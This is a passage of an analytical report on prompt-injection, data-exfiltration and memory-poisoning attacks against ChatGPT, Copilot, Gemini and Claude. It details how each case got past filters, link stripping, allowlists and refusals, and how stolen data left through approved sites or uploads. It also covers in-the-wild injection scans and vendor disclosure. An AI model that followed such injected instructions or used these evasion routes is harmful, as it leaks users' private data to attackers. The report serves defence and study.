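The difference is that an outsider chose the error and used the victim's account to store it. OpenAI describes saved memories as details that users ask ChatGPT to remember or that ChatGPT saves as useful context. A false allergy from a stranger's web page hardly fits either description. It makes sense to call this a compromise even if no data is stolen, because an outsider has changed what ChatGPT remembers about the user. The severity depends on the false detail, which can be as minor as a favorite ice cream or as serious as a dose of medicine.

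A false belief can also have the same effect as a harmful instruction. In one example from Dash and colleagues, a network guide names a particular website as the usual place to re-enter Wi-Fi login details. The guide contains no instruction to the chatbot, but if the chatbot saves the claim as a fact, a user who later asks how to reconnect may give their password to the attacker.

Such memories are hard to detect. The best of the four prompt injection filters that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks with telltale signs such as commands or repetition, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or experience. Retraining the filters on memory attacks did little to improve them overall. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the planting and the harm also happen at different times, so a filter that examines one exchange at a time never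 examines both together.

### What removes the attacker's influence

The right remedy depends on where the attacker's text is.

| Where the text is | What brings it back | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Another message in that chat | Deleting the chat |
| Saved memory | A new conversation | Deleting the memory and whatever it came from |
| Connected mailbox or stored file | The chatbot reading it again | Deleting the email or file, or disconnecting the mailbox |
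| Custom assistant | Opening the assistant | No longer using it |

Deleting a chat that involved a suspicious web page or file would not have stopped SpAIware or ZombieAgent. OpenAI stores saved memories separately from chats, so a memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from.

Deleting the memory would have stopped SpAIware's data theft unless the user visited the hostile page again. In the ZombieAgent attack, deleting the memory would have removed the rule that made ChatGPT look for the attacker's email, but the email would still have been in the mailbox. Until OpenAI fixed the flaw, the next request to summarize the inbox could have restarted the theft.

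An agent can also copy a poisoned memory. If it follows the attacker's instruction in a later task, it may save a record of that task that includes the instruction. Yang and colleagues examined cases where an agent retrieved poisoned text in a later task. At least some of that text was a copy in 18% to 40% of these cases, depending on the memory system. When they tuned the attack, the range was 37% to 63%. Deleting only the original memory would have left the copies in place.

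These attackers never had the victim's password. They got text into the account through the victim's own chatbot or browser. None of the researchers reports testing a password change, but there is no reason why it would alter the contents of memory. In this respect a poisoned memory meets the "changed credentials" part of MITRE's definition.

Blocking the route that data leaves by stops the leak but does not remove the planted text. After OpenAI fixed the Mac app in 2024, Embrace The Red advised users to review their memories for suspicious entries, which suggests that the update did not remove them. An old SpAIware memory would probably have been harmless after that, since it depended on images that the app now blocked. A rule like ZombieAgent's is more dangerous to leave behind because it makes ChatGPT take instructions from an email. If the attacker found a new way to get data out, they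 could send a new email instructing ChatGPT to use it. Blocking these routes has no effect on a false medical history, which does not depend on sending data out.

### What users can control now

OpenAI redesigned ChatGPT's memory in June 2026, which made it more convenient but in some ways harder to inspect. ChatGPT used to save individual memories during a conversation, and users could read them in a list. It now relies mainly on a background process called dreaming, which goes through past chats and builds a broader picture of the user. OpenAI introduced a first version of this process in 2025, alongside the list. Users now see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and can correct it or delete items.

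OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may leave out details, so a planted memory might not appear in it. Users can still turn off the new system and return to the old list, according to the technology news site Thurrott. The list shows each memory separately, which helps users who worry about planted ones.

Dreaming might give attackers another way in. It doesn't need an explicit request to remember something, so text from a hostile page could perhaps get into memory just by being part of an old chat. There is no direct evidence of this for ChatGPT, but Dash and colleagues tested something similar on agents that automatically summarize long conversations and save the results. When an attacker repeated a false claim several times, the agents treated it as important and saved it in 45% of cases on OpenClaw and 85% on HERMES.

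ChatGPT can also list the sources it used to personalize an answer, such as an old chat, a file or an email. This could help a user trace a strange answer to a planted memory, although OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. The option "Don't mention this again" is less useful against an attack because it makes ChatGPT mention the information less often but doesn't delete the source.

The best precaution before opening a suspicious document in ChatGPT is to start a temporary chat, which cannot create or change memories. It can still read existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting. If the user later saves the chat, it becomes a regular one, and ChatGPT may then use it for memory.

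Someone who suspects that an attacker has already planted a memory should do things in a sensible order:

1. Turn off Memory and disconnect apps such as Gmail, so that a stored rule can't load or reach the mailbox.
2. Look through the saved memories and the summary in the settings, and delete anything suspicious. Asking ChatGPT what it remembers is less reliable, because a planted memory could influence the answer.
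3. Delete the chat, file or email that the memory came from, along with any later chats that repeat it.
4. Only then turn Memory back on and reconnect the apps.

The third step matters because ChatGPT may create new memories from old chats when a user turns Memory back on, according to OpenAI. Users can delete everything in the summary at once, but this doesn't delete past chats. A user who can't work out which chat contained the attack may therefore have to delete all their chats or leave Memory off.

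## The same kinds of flaw in Copilot, Gemini, Claude and other assistants

Researchers have taken private data out of Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude with the same combination of entry, access and exit that worked on ChatGPT. By June 2025, Willison (2025) had seen one version of the attack, which sends the data out in the address of a link, in "a dozen different products". However, the safeguards that attackers had to get around differed between vendors.

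### An email to workplace Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the version that companies buy for their staff. When an employee asks a question, it searches their mailbox, files, Teams chats and internal sites for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the company Aim Security, told Microsoft that a stranger could steal from that context by sending the employee a single email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how the attack got past four safeguards:

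1. A filter inspected incoming text for prompt injections. Aim wrote the instructions as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned AI, and the filter let them through.
2. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers. It recognized the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, the formatting code that chatbots use, but missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line. The variant also worked for images.
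3. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, mostly Microsoft's own. One of them belonged to Teams and would fetch any page whose address it received. Aim put the attacker's address, with the stolen data in it, inside a Teams address, and Teams passed the request on.
4. Copilot normally names its sources. The email asked its "recipient" not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so nothing in the answer pointed to it.

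Microsoft had used the same kind of browser-enforced list to fix Bing Chat in 2023. Here too, the list limited requests to approved sites, but it could not control what those sites did with them. Aim had found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but the employee would have had to accept an invitation first, whereas the Teams route required no action from the employee.

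The email also had to come up in Copilot's search. Many such systems convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and retrieve the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. An email about a single topic has one embedding, so only questions near that topic would retrieve it.

Aim therefore looked for ways to spread the same instructions over many topics. In one of OpenAI's embedding models, swapping or adding random characters could lower a text's similarity to the original to 0.7, though a language model should still be able to read the altered text. That was lower than the similarity between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. But Aim didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so it instead sent a long email that repeated the instructions under headings such as onboarding and leave of absence. Copilot then retrieved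 the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't report how often.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim published it on June 11 as EchoLeak. The public catalog of security flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. According to Ravia, company administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack, and Microsoft confirmed that it had not affected any customers.

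Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) calls this the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. Its description of earlier attacks as largely theoretical understates them, because Rehberger had already stolen data from live products, including ChatGPT. His victims usually had to open something, whereas with EchoLeak the employee only had to use Copilot normally.

Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft now strips images and the overlooked type of link from outside content before Copilot reads it. They also recommend labeling outside text so that the model won't follow instructions in it. This may help somewhat, but Ye and colleagues' experiments with role labels suggest that models often go by how a text sounds rather than how it is labeled.

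### A second route through an approved site

A year later, *SearchLeak* (2026), by the security company Varonis, described a similar way to get data out of the same product. The attack began with a link to Copilot's search page on a genuine Microsoft site, with a prompt in the address. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot searched their mailbox and put the title of an email in an image address. In the example, the title contained a security code.

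Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any HTML in Copilot's answer into harmless text, but it ran only once the answer was complete. Browsers display an answer as it arrives, so the employee's browser requested the image before the safeguard took effect. Varonis recommends making the HTML harmless as the answer is displayed, which would remove this delay.

The browser's list of approved sites would still have blocked the attacker's server, but it allowed bing.com, and Bing's search-by-image feature fetches a picture from any address it receives. The list Ravia published in 2025 already included bing.com. Anyone who checked that list for sites that, like Teams, fetched pages on request might have found this route then.

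Microsoft fixed SearchLeak as CVE-2026-42824 and rated it critical. The numerical scores were lower, at 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database (The Hacker News, 2026). Varonis presented a proof of concept and did not report any real attacks.

Willison recorded another Microsoft case in May 2026. An agent could send messages containing images from outside sites. When the user opened a message, the images leaked data, which could include ready-to-use download links for files in OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service.

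### Asking consumer Copilot twice

In August 2025, according to Windows Central (2026), Varonis reported an attack on Copilot's free consumer version that started with one click on a genuine Microsoft link. The link contained a prompt, like the ChatGPT links Tenable had studied, and Copilot ran it as soon as the page opened. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) notes that LayerX had found the same entry point in Perplexity, an AI search engine.

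To steal anything, Varonis had to make Copilot request a web address containing the user's data. Copilot had two safeguards against this. It usually would not open an address without a good reason, so the researchers disguised the request as a puzzle about a picture of a bird. It could also remove sensitive data from the address before opening it.

The second safeguard covered only the first request. Varonis told Copilot to carry out every action twice and compare the results, supposedly to catch mistakes. In a test with a made-up secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase from the address on the first attempt but sent it on the second. Varonis suspects that Microsoft skipped the later checks to save time.

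The attack depended on the model following the attacker's instructions, but the repetition exploited an ordinary software error. A check on outgoing data has to cover every request, because a check on only the first will miss any data sent in the second.

Once Copilot had contacted the attacker's server, the server could reply with the next instruction. In Varonis' demonstration, Copilot sent the time, then the user's location, then what it knew about the user and finally a summary of their last conversation. The attacker could choose each instruction after seeing the previous answer. Inspecting the original link would have revealed only the first instruction. The exchange continued even after the user closed the Copilot tab.

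Microsoft had fixed Reprompt by January 13, 2026. Reprompt did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot, although SearchLeak later showed that Microsoft 365 Copilot also accepted prompts from links.

Varonis reported another flaw in consumer Copilot in December 2025, before Reprompt was fixed, so it was not a bypass of that fix. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes how the researchers asked Copilot why a link could not run a prompt by itself, then kept asking follow-up questions about its explanations. Copilot eventually named an undocumented setting and said Microsoft had disabled it. When the researchers added the setting to a link, the prompt ran, so the setting still worked.

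The attack could reach Gmail, Google Drive and other accounts that the user had connected to Copilot. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. The attack sent data out through Copilot's feature for fetching and summarizing web pages, and encoded it first to help avoid filters that look for passwords.

CoSnitch could also persist through Copilot's memory. Hidden text on a web page could write to that memory when the user asked for a summary. Varonis reports that the planted memory remains after the user changes their password and ends all open sessions.

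Microsoft released its fixes on August 18, 2026, about eight months after the report. The United Nations University (UNU) gives the identifier as CVE-2026-24301 and the severity score as 8.8. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone used the attack.

### Search history and server logs in Gemini

Google had already blocked the easiest ways to get data out of Gemini when Tenable examined it in 2025. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) reports that Gemini no longer displayed images from arbitrary addresses, routed links through a google.com address, and sometimes refused to answer when it detected a prompt injection. Tenable looked for places where Google might not expect hostile text, and for a way to send data out other than through the displayed answer.

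Tenable found one such entry point in the user's search history, which Gemini could use to personalize its answers. A hostile website could make a visitor's browser start a Google search for words the attacker had chosen, then stop it before the results page appeared. The search still went into the visitor's history. Gemini ignored searches that were too long, so Tenable split its instructions across several. It also repeated them, because a few searches could get lost in a heavy Google user's history.

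When the user later talked to Gemini, it treated the planted searches as instructions. These searches could make Gemini put the user's location and saved information (Gemini's version of memory) into a link that sent the data to the attacker if the user clicked it. The user did not have to ask about a web page or open a suspicious document, and could have visited the hostile site some time earlier.

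Tenable used Gemini's browsing tool to send data out without the user clicking anything. A plain request to send the saved information to an outside site failed because Gemini treated it as suspicious. But Gemini could show users its reasoning, which revealed the format of its internal commands for opening a page. When Tenable wrote its request in that format, Gemini filled in the private data and opened the attacker's address. ShadowLeak sent data out in much the same way, and in both cases the displayed answer contained nothing suspicious.

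Tenable found another unexpected way to get instructions into Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps companies manage programs on Google's servers. Every time a browser visits a website, it sends a short text identifying itself, which the site normally records in a log. Anyone can change this text, so Tenable replaced it with instructions and visited a site belonging to a pretend victim. When the victim asked Gemini to explain the log entry, the explanation included a phishing link.

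The attacker needed only the address of one of the victim company's public services, not an account with the company, and could send the same text to many companies at once. Tenable thinks an attacker might also have had Gemini look up weaknesses in a company's setup and put them in a link, but did not demonstrate this.

Google fixed all three flaws before Tenable published its findings on September 30, 2025. It withdrew the search personalization model that Tenable had attacked, stopped showing clickable links in log summaries and blocked the browsing tool from sending out data during indirect prompt injections. Tenable doesn't explain how the last fix works, so it is hard to judge how easily an attacker might get around it.

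Attacks can also reach Gemini by more familiar routes. Nassi, Cohen and Yair used calendar invitations, which, like email, let a stranger put text into someone's account. Rehberger's delayed attack on Gemini's memory began with an uploaded document.

### Claude's own upload service as the exit

Anthropic runs Claude's code in a sandbox that can contact only a short list of approved sites. In October 2025 Rehberger noticed that the first site on the list was Anthropic's own. That site hosts the company's API, which lets other people's programs use Claude and can also store files.

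Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes an attack that began when the user asked Claude to summarize a document. Instructions in the document made Claude copy the user's last conversation into a file and upload it with the attacker's API key, a secret code that identifies the account a program is using. The file therefore went to the attacker's Anthropic account. According to the documentation Rehberger consulted, one upload could contain up to 30 megabytes, enough for many long conversations. ZombieAgent, by contrast, had to send its data one character at a time.

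The attack worked the first time Rehberger tried it, but Claude then kept refusing, apparently because the document contained an API key. Encoding the instructions did not reliably get past the refusals, but surrounding them with a lot of harmless code did.

Users had reason to think the sandbox was safe, because its setting allowed access to "package managers only" (sites that supply ready-made code). SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* notes that network access was on by default for certain plans. However, Anthropic's documentation warned that Claude could leak data and advised users to watch it and stop it if it behaved unexpectedly.

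Rehberger reported the flaw on October 25. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, because it considered the flaw a model safety issue. On October 30 it reversed itself, confirmed that data theft of this kind was in scope and blamed a mistake in its process. Rehberger proposed that the sandbox communicate only with the signed-in user's account.

This route for stealing data was still open when Anthropic launched Cowork on January 12, 2026 (Willison, 2026). Cowork is an agent for office work that can read and change files in a folder on the user's computer. Two days after the launch, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same kind of theft in Cowork. In the demonstration, a user connected a folder of real estate documents and uploaded a Word file that was supposed to teach Claude how to analyze them. The file contained instructions in tiny white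 letters. Cowork uploaded a loan estimate containing partial Social Security numbers to the attacker's account without asking for approval.

PromptArmor used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for this demonstration. In a separate test, the more resistant Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records.

Anthropic had again advised users to watch for suspicious actions. Willison thought this was unfair to people who aren't programmers, and it does seem a lot to expect of someone who bought Cowork to organize their files. According to *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026), Anthropic then confirmed that it planned to change how Cowork's virtual machine, the simulated computer that runs its code, used the API.

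Anthropic explained the fix in *How we contain Claude across products*, which Willison (2026) called a "fantastic overview" at the end of May. A program inside the virtual machine now intercepts requests to the API and passes on only those that carry the session's own code, so it rejects an attacker's key. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because, by the time an upload reaches Anthropic's servers, it looks like any other customer's. Rehberger had suggested a similar fix in October.

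Anthropic, which had thought of the list as a set of safe destinations, also concluded that approving a site permits everything that anyone can do there. The same applies to the Teams and Bing addresses in Copilot and to the storage accounts that url_safe trusted in ChatGPT.

### Ordinary Claude chats and the desktop app

Anthropic's post describes this fix only for Cowork. In March 2026, Luz of Oasis Security, another security company, used the same route to get data out of an ordinary Claude chat (*Three Vulnerabilities, One Click*, 2026). The attack started with a link that filled in a prompt on the Claude website. The user saw a harmless request, but pressing Enter also sent instructions inside HTML tags, which the text box did not display.

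Luz first considered having Claude send the stolen data as a message through the attacker's API account, but Anthropic doesn't let account holders read the prompts sent with their keys. Uploading the data as a file worked better, because the attacker could not download the file directly but could ask Claude to read it out. To get Claude to make the upload, the instructions presented it as a programming exercise with a fake key that was bound to fail.

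An attacker could have bought a Google ad to get people to click. Any address that began with claude.com and a certain path forwarded visitors to a site the attacker chose, so the ad could display the real claude.com name. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had fixed the hidden-text flaw and was still working on the others.

Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* describes a related attack on Claude's desktop app, in which a link could open the app and send a prompt without the user pressing Enter. The prompt appeared in the conversation, but the app collapsed long messages, which hid the hostile part. The attack used the same upload route to steal past conversations. If the user had given Claude access to local files, the prompt could tell it to add a hidden connection to every program it wrote later in that session. The user would approve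 the new program because they had asked for it, and running it would give the attacker control.

Anthropic fixed the automatic sending in version 1.1.2321 of the app. Oasis Security does not report whether the upload route is closed.

Pasted prompts, which Check Point used against ChatGPT, have also worked on Claude. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send out the login details for a cloud service, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic points out that little marked the prompt as an attack, since the instructions came from Claude's own user.

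### Newer agents and a comparison

Workplace assistants from smaller vendors have similar problems. Varonis has reported a one-click data leak in the assistant made by Atlassian, which sells project-management software. The newest personal agents are harder to assess because no detailed report of this kind seems to have appeared on Meta's Muse or OpenAI's Dots. There also seems to be no such report on a flaw in xAI's Grok from the second half of 2026, although Willison's 2025 list included an earlier Grok case.

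This is weak evidence that those products are safe. EchoLeak and Reprompt each took about five months from first report to publication, and CoSnitch took eight. If someone found a serious flaw in one of the new agents this autumn, the public might not hear of it until well into 2027.

The table compares the main cases, with one from ChatGPT for reference.

| Product and attack | Entry | Exit | Persistence | Fix |
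|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ZombieAgent | Shared file, then email | Ready-made web addresses | Rules in memory | December 2025 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | Email | Image request through Teams | Email stays in the mailbox | May 2025 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, SearchLeak | Link containing a prompt | Image request through Bing | None shown | By June 2026 |
| Consumer Copilot, Reprompt | Link containing a prompt | Repeated page requests | Continues after the tab closes | By January 2026 |
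| Consumer Copilot, CoSnitch | Link, or web page | Page request | Planted memory | August 2026 |
| Gemini | Planted searches | Page request, or link the user clicks | Searches stay in the history | By September 2025 |
| Gemini Cloud Assist | Text in a server log | None shown (phishing link) | Entry stays in the log | By September 2025 |
| Claude chat | Document, or link with hidden text | Upload to the attacker's account | None shown | Hidden text by March 2026; upload route unclear |
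| Claude Cowork | Document | Upload to the attacker's account | None shown | By May 2026 |

Having the most rows in the table doesn't make Microsoft's Copilot the least safe. Three of its four rows come from Varonis, which had good reason to keep looking at Copilot after Reprompt. If its researchers had started with Gemini, the table might look quite different. The number of rows also depends on how findings are counted. Varonis combined three weaknesses into SearchLeak, while Tenable presented its three Gemini findings separately. To compare the products' safety, someone would have to try the same attacks on all of them, with the same effort, and also report the attacks that failed.

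## What is known about attacks on real users

Nearly all the public evidence on data theft from chatbots comes from researchers who attacked accounts they controlled. There is also good evidence that people put instructions for AI systems on websites and in email links. But there seems to be no public report of a criminal using prompt injection to take private data from users of a consumer chatbot.

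The proofs of concept include more than 20 published attacks on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude since 2023. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) describes another, in which researchers extracted chats and other personal information from Grok. The attack still worked on August 20, although xAI had known about it since June. In 2023, Rehberger took data from another person, but that person was a volunteer.

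Reports on these attacks often say that nobody is known to have used the flaw. This is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who could have detected an attack. Microsoft can search its own records, so its statement that EchoLeak affected no customers is some evidence that none were affected. Check Point writes that there is "no indication of exploitation in the wild" of the domain-name channel it found in ChatGPT, but most traces of an attack would be in OpenAI's logs, which Check Point presumably could not read.

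### Instructions found on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) published the largest count so far in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They took about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and searched the pages at 1.2 billion addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. They found more through two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387 injections.

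| What the text was meant to do | Injections | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Make it produce random numbers |
| Protect content or personal information | 4,093 | Forbid training on the page |
| Expose AI visitors | 3,096 | Make a bot use a telltale word in a form |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Replace the task for no obvious reason |
| Improve someone's reputation | 1,521 | Ask for positive reviews only |
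| Steal data | 13 | Ask for the system prompt |

(The numbers add up to more than 15,387 because some injections had several purposes.)

Nine of the 13 attempts at theft asked for the system prompt, which normally contains the developer's instructions rather than the user's secrets, and only four asked for secrets. Most of the rest seems to come from website owners who object to the programs that collect their pages for AI companies. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had written about 81% of the injections themselves. Comments and other contributions from visitors, the route Tenable used against ChatGPT, accounted for 1.8%.

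These injections also don't work very well. In 5,200 trials, Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarize pages containing injections. Smaller models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its formatting codes, the rate was 0.2% to 1.1%.

Google also searched Common Crawl and published its results in April 2026. It looked for well-known phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match and had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a page that lured AI visitors to another page where the text never finished loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, but they were crude, and the example Google gave was a website author's experiment. Google did not find significant numbers of the more advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025.

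The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google takes this as a sign of growing interest, but it gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote that attackers were "actively" weaponizing indirect prompt injection and described 12 live cases. One site had hidden instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another tried to make them buy running shoes. A page selling "military glasses" contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve the scam. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working on an ad reviewer in actual use.

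Unit 42 reports that 28.6% of the injections it detected sought irrelevant output and 14.2% sought to destroy data, but it doesn't say how many it detected. It rates severity by what would happen if an instruction worked, so a personal website with a visible footer asking for a company's contact details counts as "critical". These are real attempts, and some of the people behind them clearly want money, but Unit 42 offers little evidence on whether anyone has lost any.

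A smaller search, Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, found ten injections on live sites, including one meant to steal API keys. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint thinks the use of the same templates on several domains points to organized tools. That is possible, but templates can also spread because people copy them as jokes. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections, and the most common one was just a request for random numbers.

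### What the scans would miss

Khodayari and colleagues, Google and Forcepoint all started their searches from familiar phrases, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. The attacks that worked best on real products tend to avoid these phrases. The EchoLeak email never mentioned AI, and the email that took over ChatGPT in half of OpenAI's tests read like office correspondence. Searching for familiar phrases mostly finds blunt attacks, which partly explains why these studies report low sophistication.

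An attacker can also hide a hostile page from the Common Crawl archive by showing it only to ChatGPT's search software, as Tenable did. The archive would have stored the harmless version.

The archive leaves out most social media. It also excludes private email and shared files, which were the entry points for ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and EchoLeak. It is therefore good evidence of what a chatbot might find on an ordinary public page, but it offers almost none about attacks aimed at a specific person, such as a message sent to a company's accountant.

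### Companies that planted favorable memories

The best-documented attempts to manipulate ordinary users' chatbots came from legitimate businesses. Microsoft (2026) found 50 promotional prompts by reviewing AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. The 31 companies behind them worked in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one of them sold security products.

Clicking one of the "Summarize with AI" buttons or similar links opened an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt requested a summary of the page, but it also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations. The most aggressive prompts contained a whole sales pitch, with product features, for the assistant to store.

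Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning" and compares it to adware, unwanted software that shows advertisements. It traced the practice to free tools that generate such buttons, including a code package called CiteMET. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". A company can add the buttons to its website by installing a plugin, so the people responsible may see this as ordinary marketing.

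The total number of links is unknown. Fifty prompts could mean 50 links or a million, because one prompt can appear in any number of emails. Microsoft gave its customers a search that shows which employees clicked such links, but it did not publish how many clicks there were or how many assistants saved the memory. The attacks' success varied between products and over time, and some behaviors reported earlier no longer worked when Microsoft tried them.

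The links targeted Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, among others. By July 2025 OpenAI had added protections against links that submit their prompts automatically, so some ChatGPT users may have had to press Enter themselves. That would not have protected people who saw a request for a summary and pressed Enter without reading the rest of the prompt.

Poisoned memories mostly affect answers on related topics, which is enough for a seller of invoicing software who only wants to reach people asking about invoicing. The harm to those users may be small if the software is decent. It is more serious in the case of the finance blog in Microsoft's sample that tried to become the assistant's preferred source on cryptocurrency.

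Microsoft also worries that if an assistant has learned to trust a site, it might trust the comments strangers post there. This is plausible, but Microsoft offers no test of it.

None of this involved stealing data, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers behind the prompts. But it searched for words such as "remember" and "trusted source", so it could have missed a link in the same email traffic that asked the assistant to send out the user's latest emails.

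### The Binance theft

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and an AI tool played some part. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies the accusation.

Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, gives the sequence from Binance's own incident report:

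1. In June an engineer on the team that looks after Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were.
2. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a job. After several interviews with a company that did not exist, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
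3. On October 20 the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers.
4. On October 29 they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others.

The AI tool belonged to Binance and was not a consumer chatbot. These accounts don't explain how the attackers used it. They may have injected a prompt or, since they already controlled an employee's computer, simply typed requests as that employee could. In that case, they did not deceive the model about whose instructions it was following in the way a hostile web page does.

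The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* quotes Ori Segal, whose company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls. He thinks the only new part of the attack was the use of the victim's own AI tool. He says the rest involved a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permissions, and "none of it required a model".

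The theft is therefore not a confirmed loss from a consumer chatbot, but it shows that criminals will use an AI tool with access to valuable systems if they come across one.

### Two explanations for the lack of known victims

Perhaps criminals rarely steal data through chatbots because they have easier methods. Binance's attackers had five months and a lot of money at stake, and they used fake jobs and malware. A phishing email can work on anyone who reads email, while ShadowLeak needed a victim who had connected Gmail to ChatGPT and then used Deep Research on it. Vendors have also fixed many of these flaws by the time the details appear, so a criminal often can't copy a published attack. Google makes a similar argument about effort and reward, and says that hijacked AI systems used to be too unreliable to be worth much to an attacker.

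The promotional buttons fit this explanation. Planting a memory costs a company almost nothing and may bring in customers, and dozens of companies tried it without any help from security researchers. Criminals would probably steal data through chatbots too if it became as easy and as safe for them. They may be starting to, as *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for it. Google also expects more attacks as AI systems become more capable and attackers automate their work.

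The other explanation is that thefts happen and nobody notices. When the chatbot sends data from its vendor's servers, neither the victim's computer nor an employer's network has a record of it, and there is no malware to find afterward. If a thief takes a password from someone's inbox and uses it a month later, the victim will probably blame a breach at a shop or having reused the password.

Companies can also overlook theft from their own systems. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the security researcher HD Moore sent about two million prompts to AI services between July and November 2026. Each contained a unique fake secret, such as a password or the key to an empty cloud account, and went to only one provider. Moore controlled the systems where the secrets could be used, so any attempt to use one showed him which provider had leaked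 it. He found that three providers had suffered breaches without knowing it. These breaches were not prompt injections, but an AI company that can miss a break-in could also miss a few odd web requests among millions of ordinary ones.

Both explanations can be true, but the first probably accounts for more of what happens on the open web. A scan finds attempts whether or not victims notice them. If criminals were stealing data from large numbers of people through ordinary web pages, the scan should have found more than four requests for secrets among 15,387 injections, even if it missed the clever ones. The scans can't rule out careful email attacks on selected people, and a modest number of those could have succeeded without leaving a public trace.

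### Evidence that would separate them

Vendors could do the most to settle the question by searching their old logs for signs of an attack after fixing a flaw, and publishing how many affected accounts they found. ZombieAgent, for instance, would have left a recognizable series of requests to nearly identical addresses. If several such searches covered long periods and found nothing, attackers probably do prefer other methods. Finding even a few hundred affected accounts would show that the lack of reports had been misleading.

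A hostile email usually stays in the mailbox after an attack, so email providers such as Google and Microsoft could search stored messages for hidden instructions telling an assistant to send data somewhere. They would need to search by meaning rather than by familiar phrases, without exposing people's private mail.

Researchers could also adapt Moore's method to chatbots. They could set up many mailboxes, put a unique fake password in each and connect half of them to a chatbot that summarizes the mail every day. If thieves used passwords mainly from the connected half, the chatbot or its vendor would be the likely source of the leak. A third group, connected to the chatbot but receiving no mail from strangers, would help distinguish prompt injection from a break-in at the vendor.

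The experiment would have to be large. If none of 10,000 connected mailboxes leaked in a year, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, or 30,000 victims a year among 100 million similar users. Attackers who choose their victims carefully might also ignore invented people with dull mailboxes.

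## How vendors judge, fix and disclose reported flaws

Researchers usually tell the vendor about a flaw before the public. The vendor then decides whether it is a security problem, how serious it is and what to pay for it. OpenAI takes most reports through Bugcrowd, which runs reward programs, or bug bounties, for other companies. Anthropic uses a similar service, HackerOne, and Microsoft has its own portal. OpenAI's security program gave rewards for 409 flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

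### Getting a report accepted

On September 26, 2025, Radware reported ZombieAgent, the attack that spelled out private data through ready-made web addresses. Bugcrowd asked for more details within two hours, and Radware sent them the next day. By September 30, Bugcrowd had reproduced the attack and forwarded the report to OpenAI. Four weeks later, Radware asked for an update, and Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again. OpenAI fixed the flaw on December 16.

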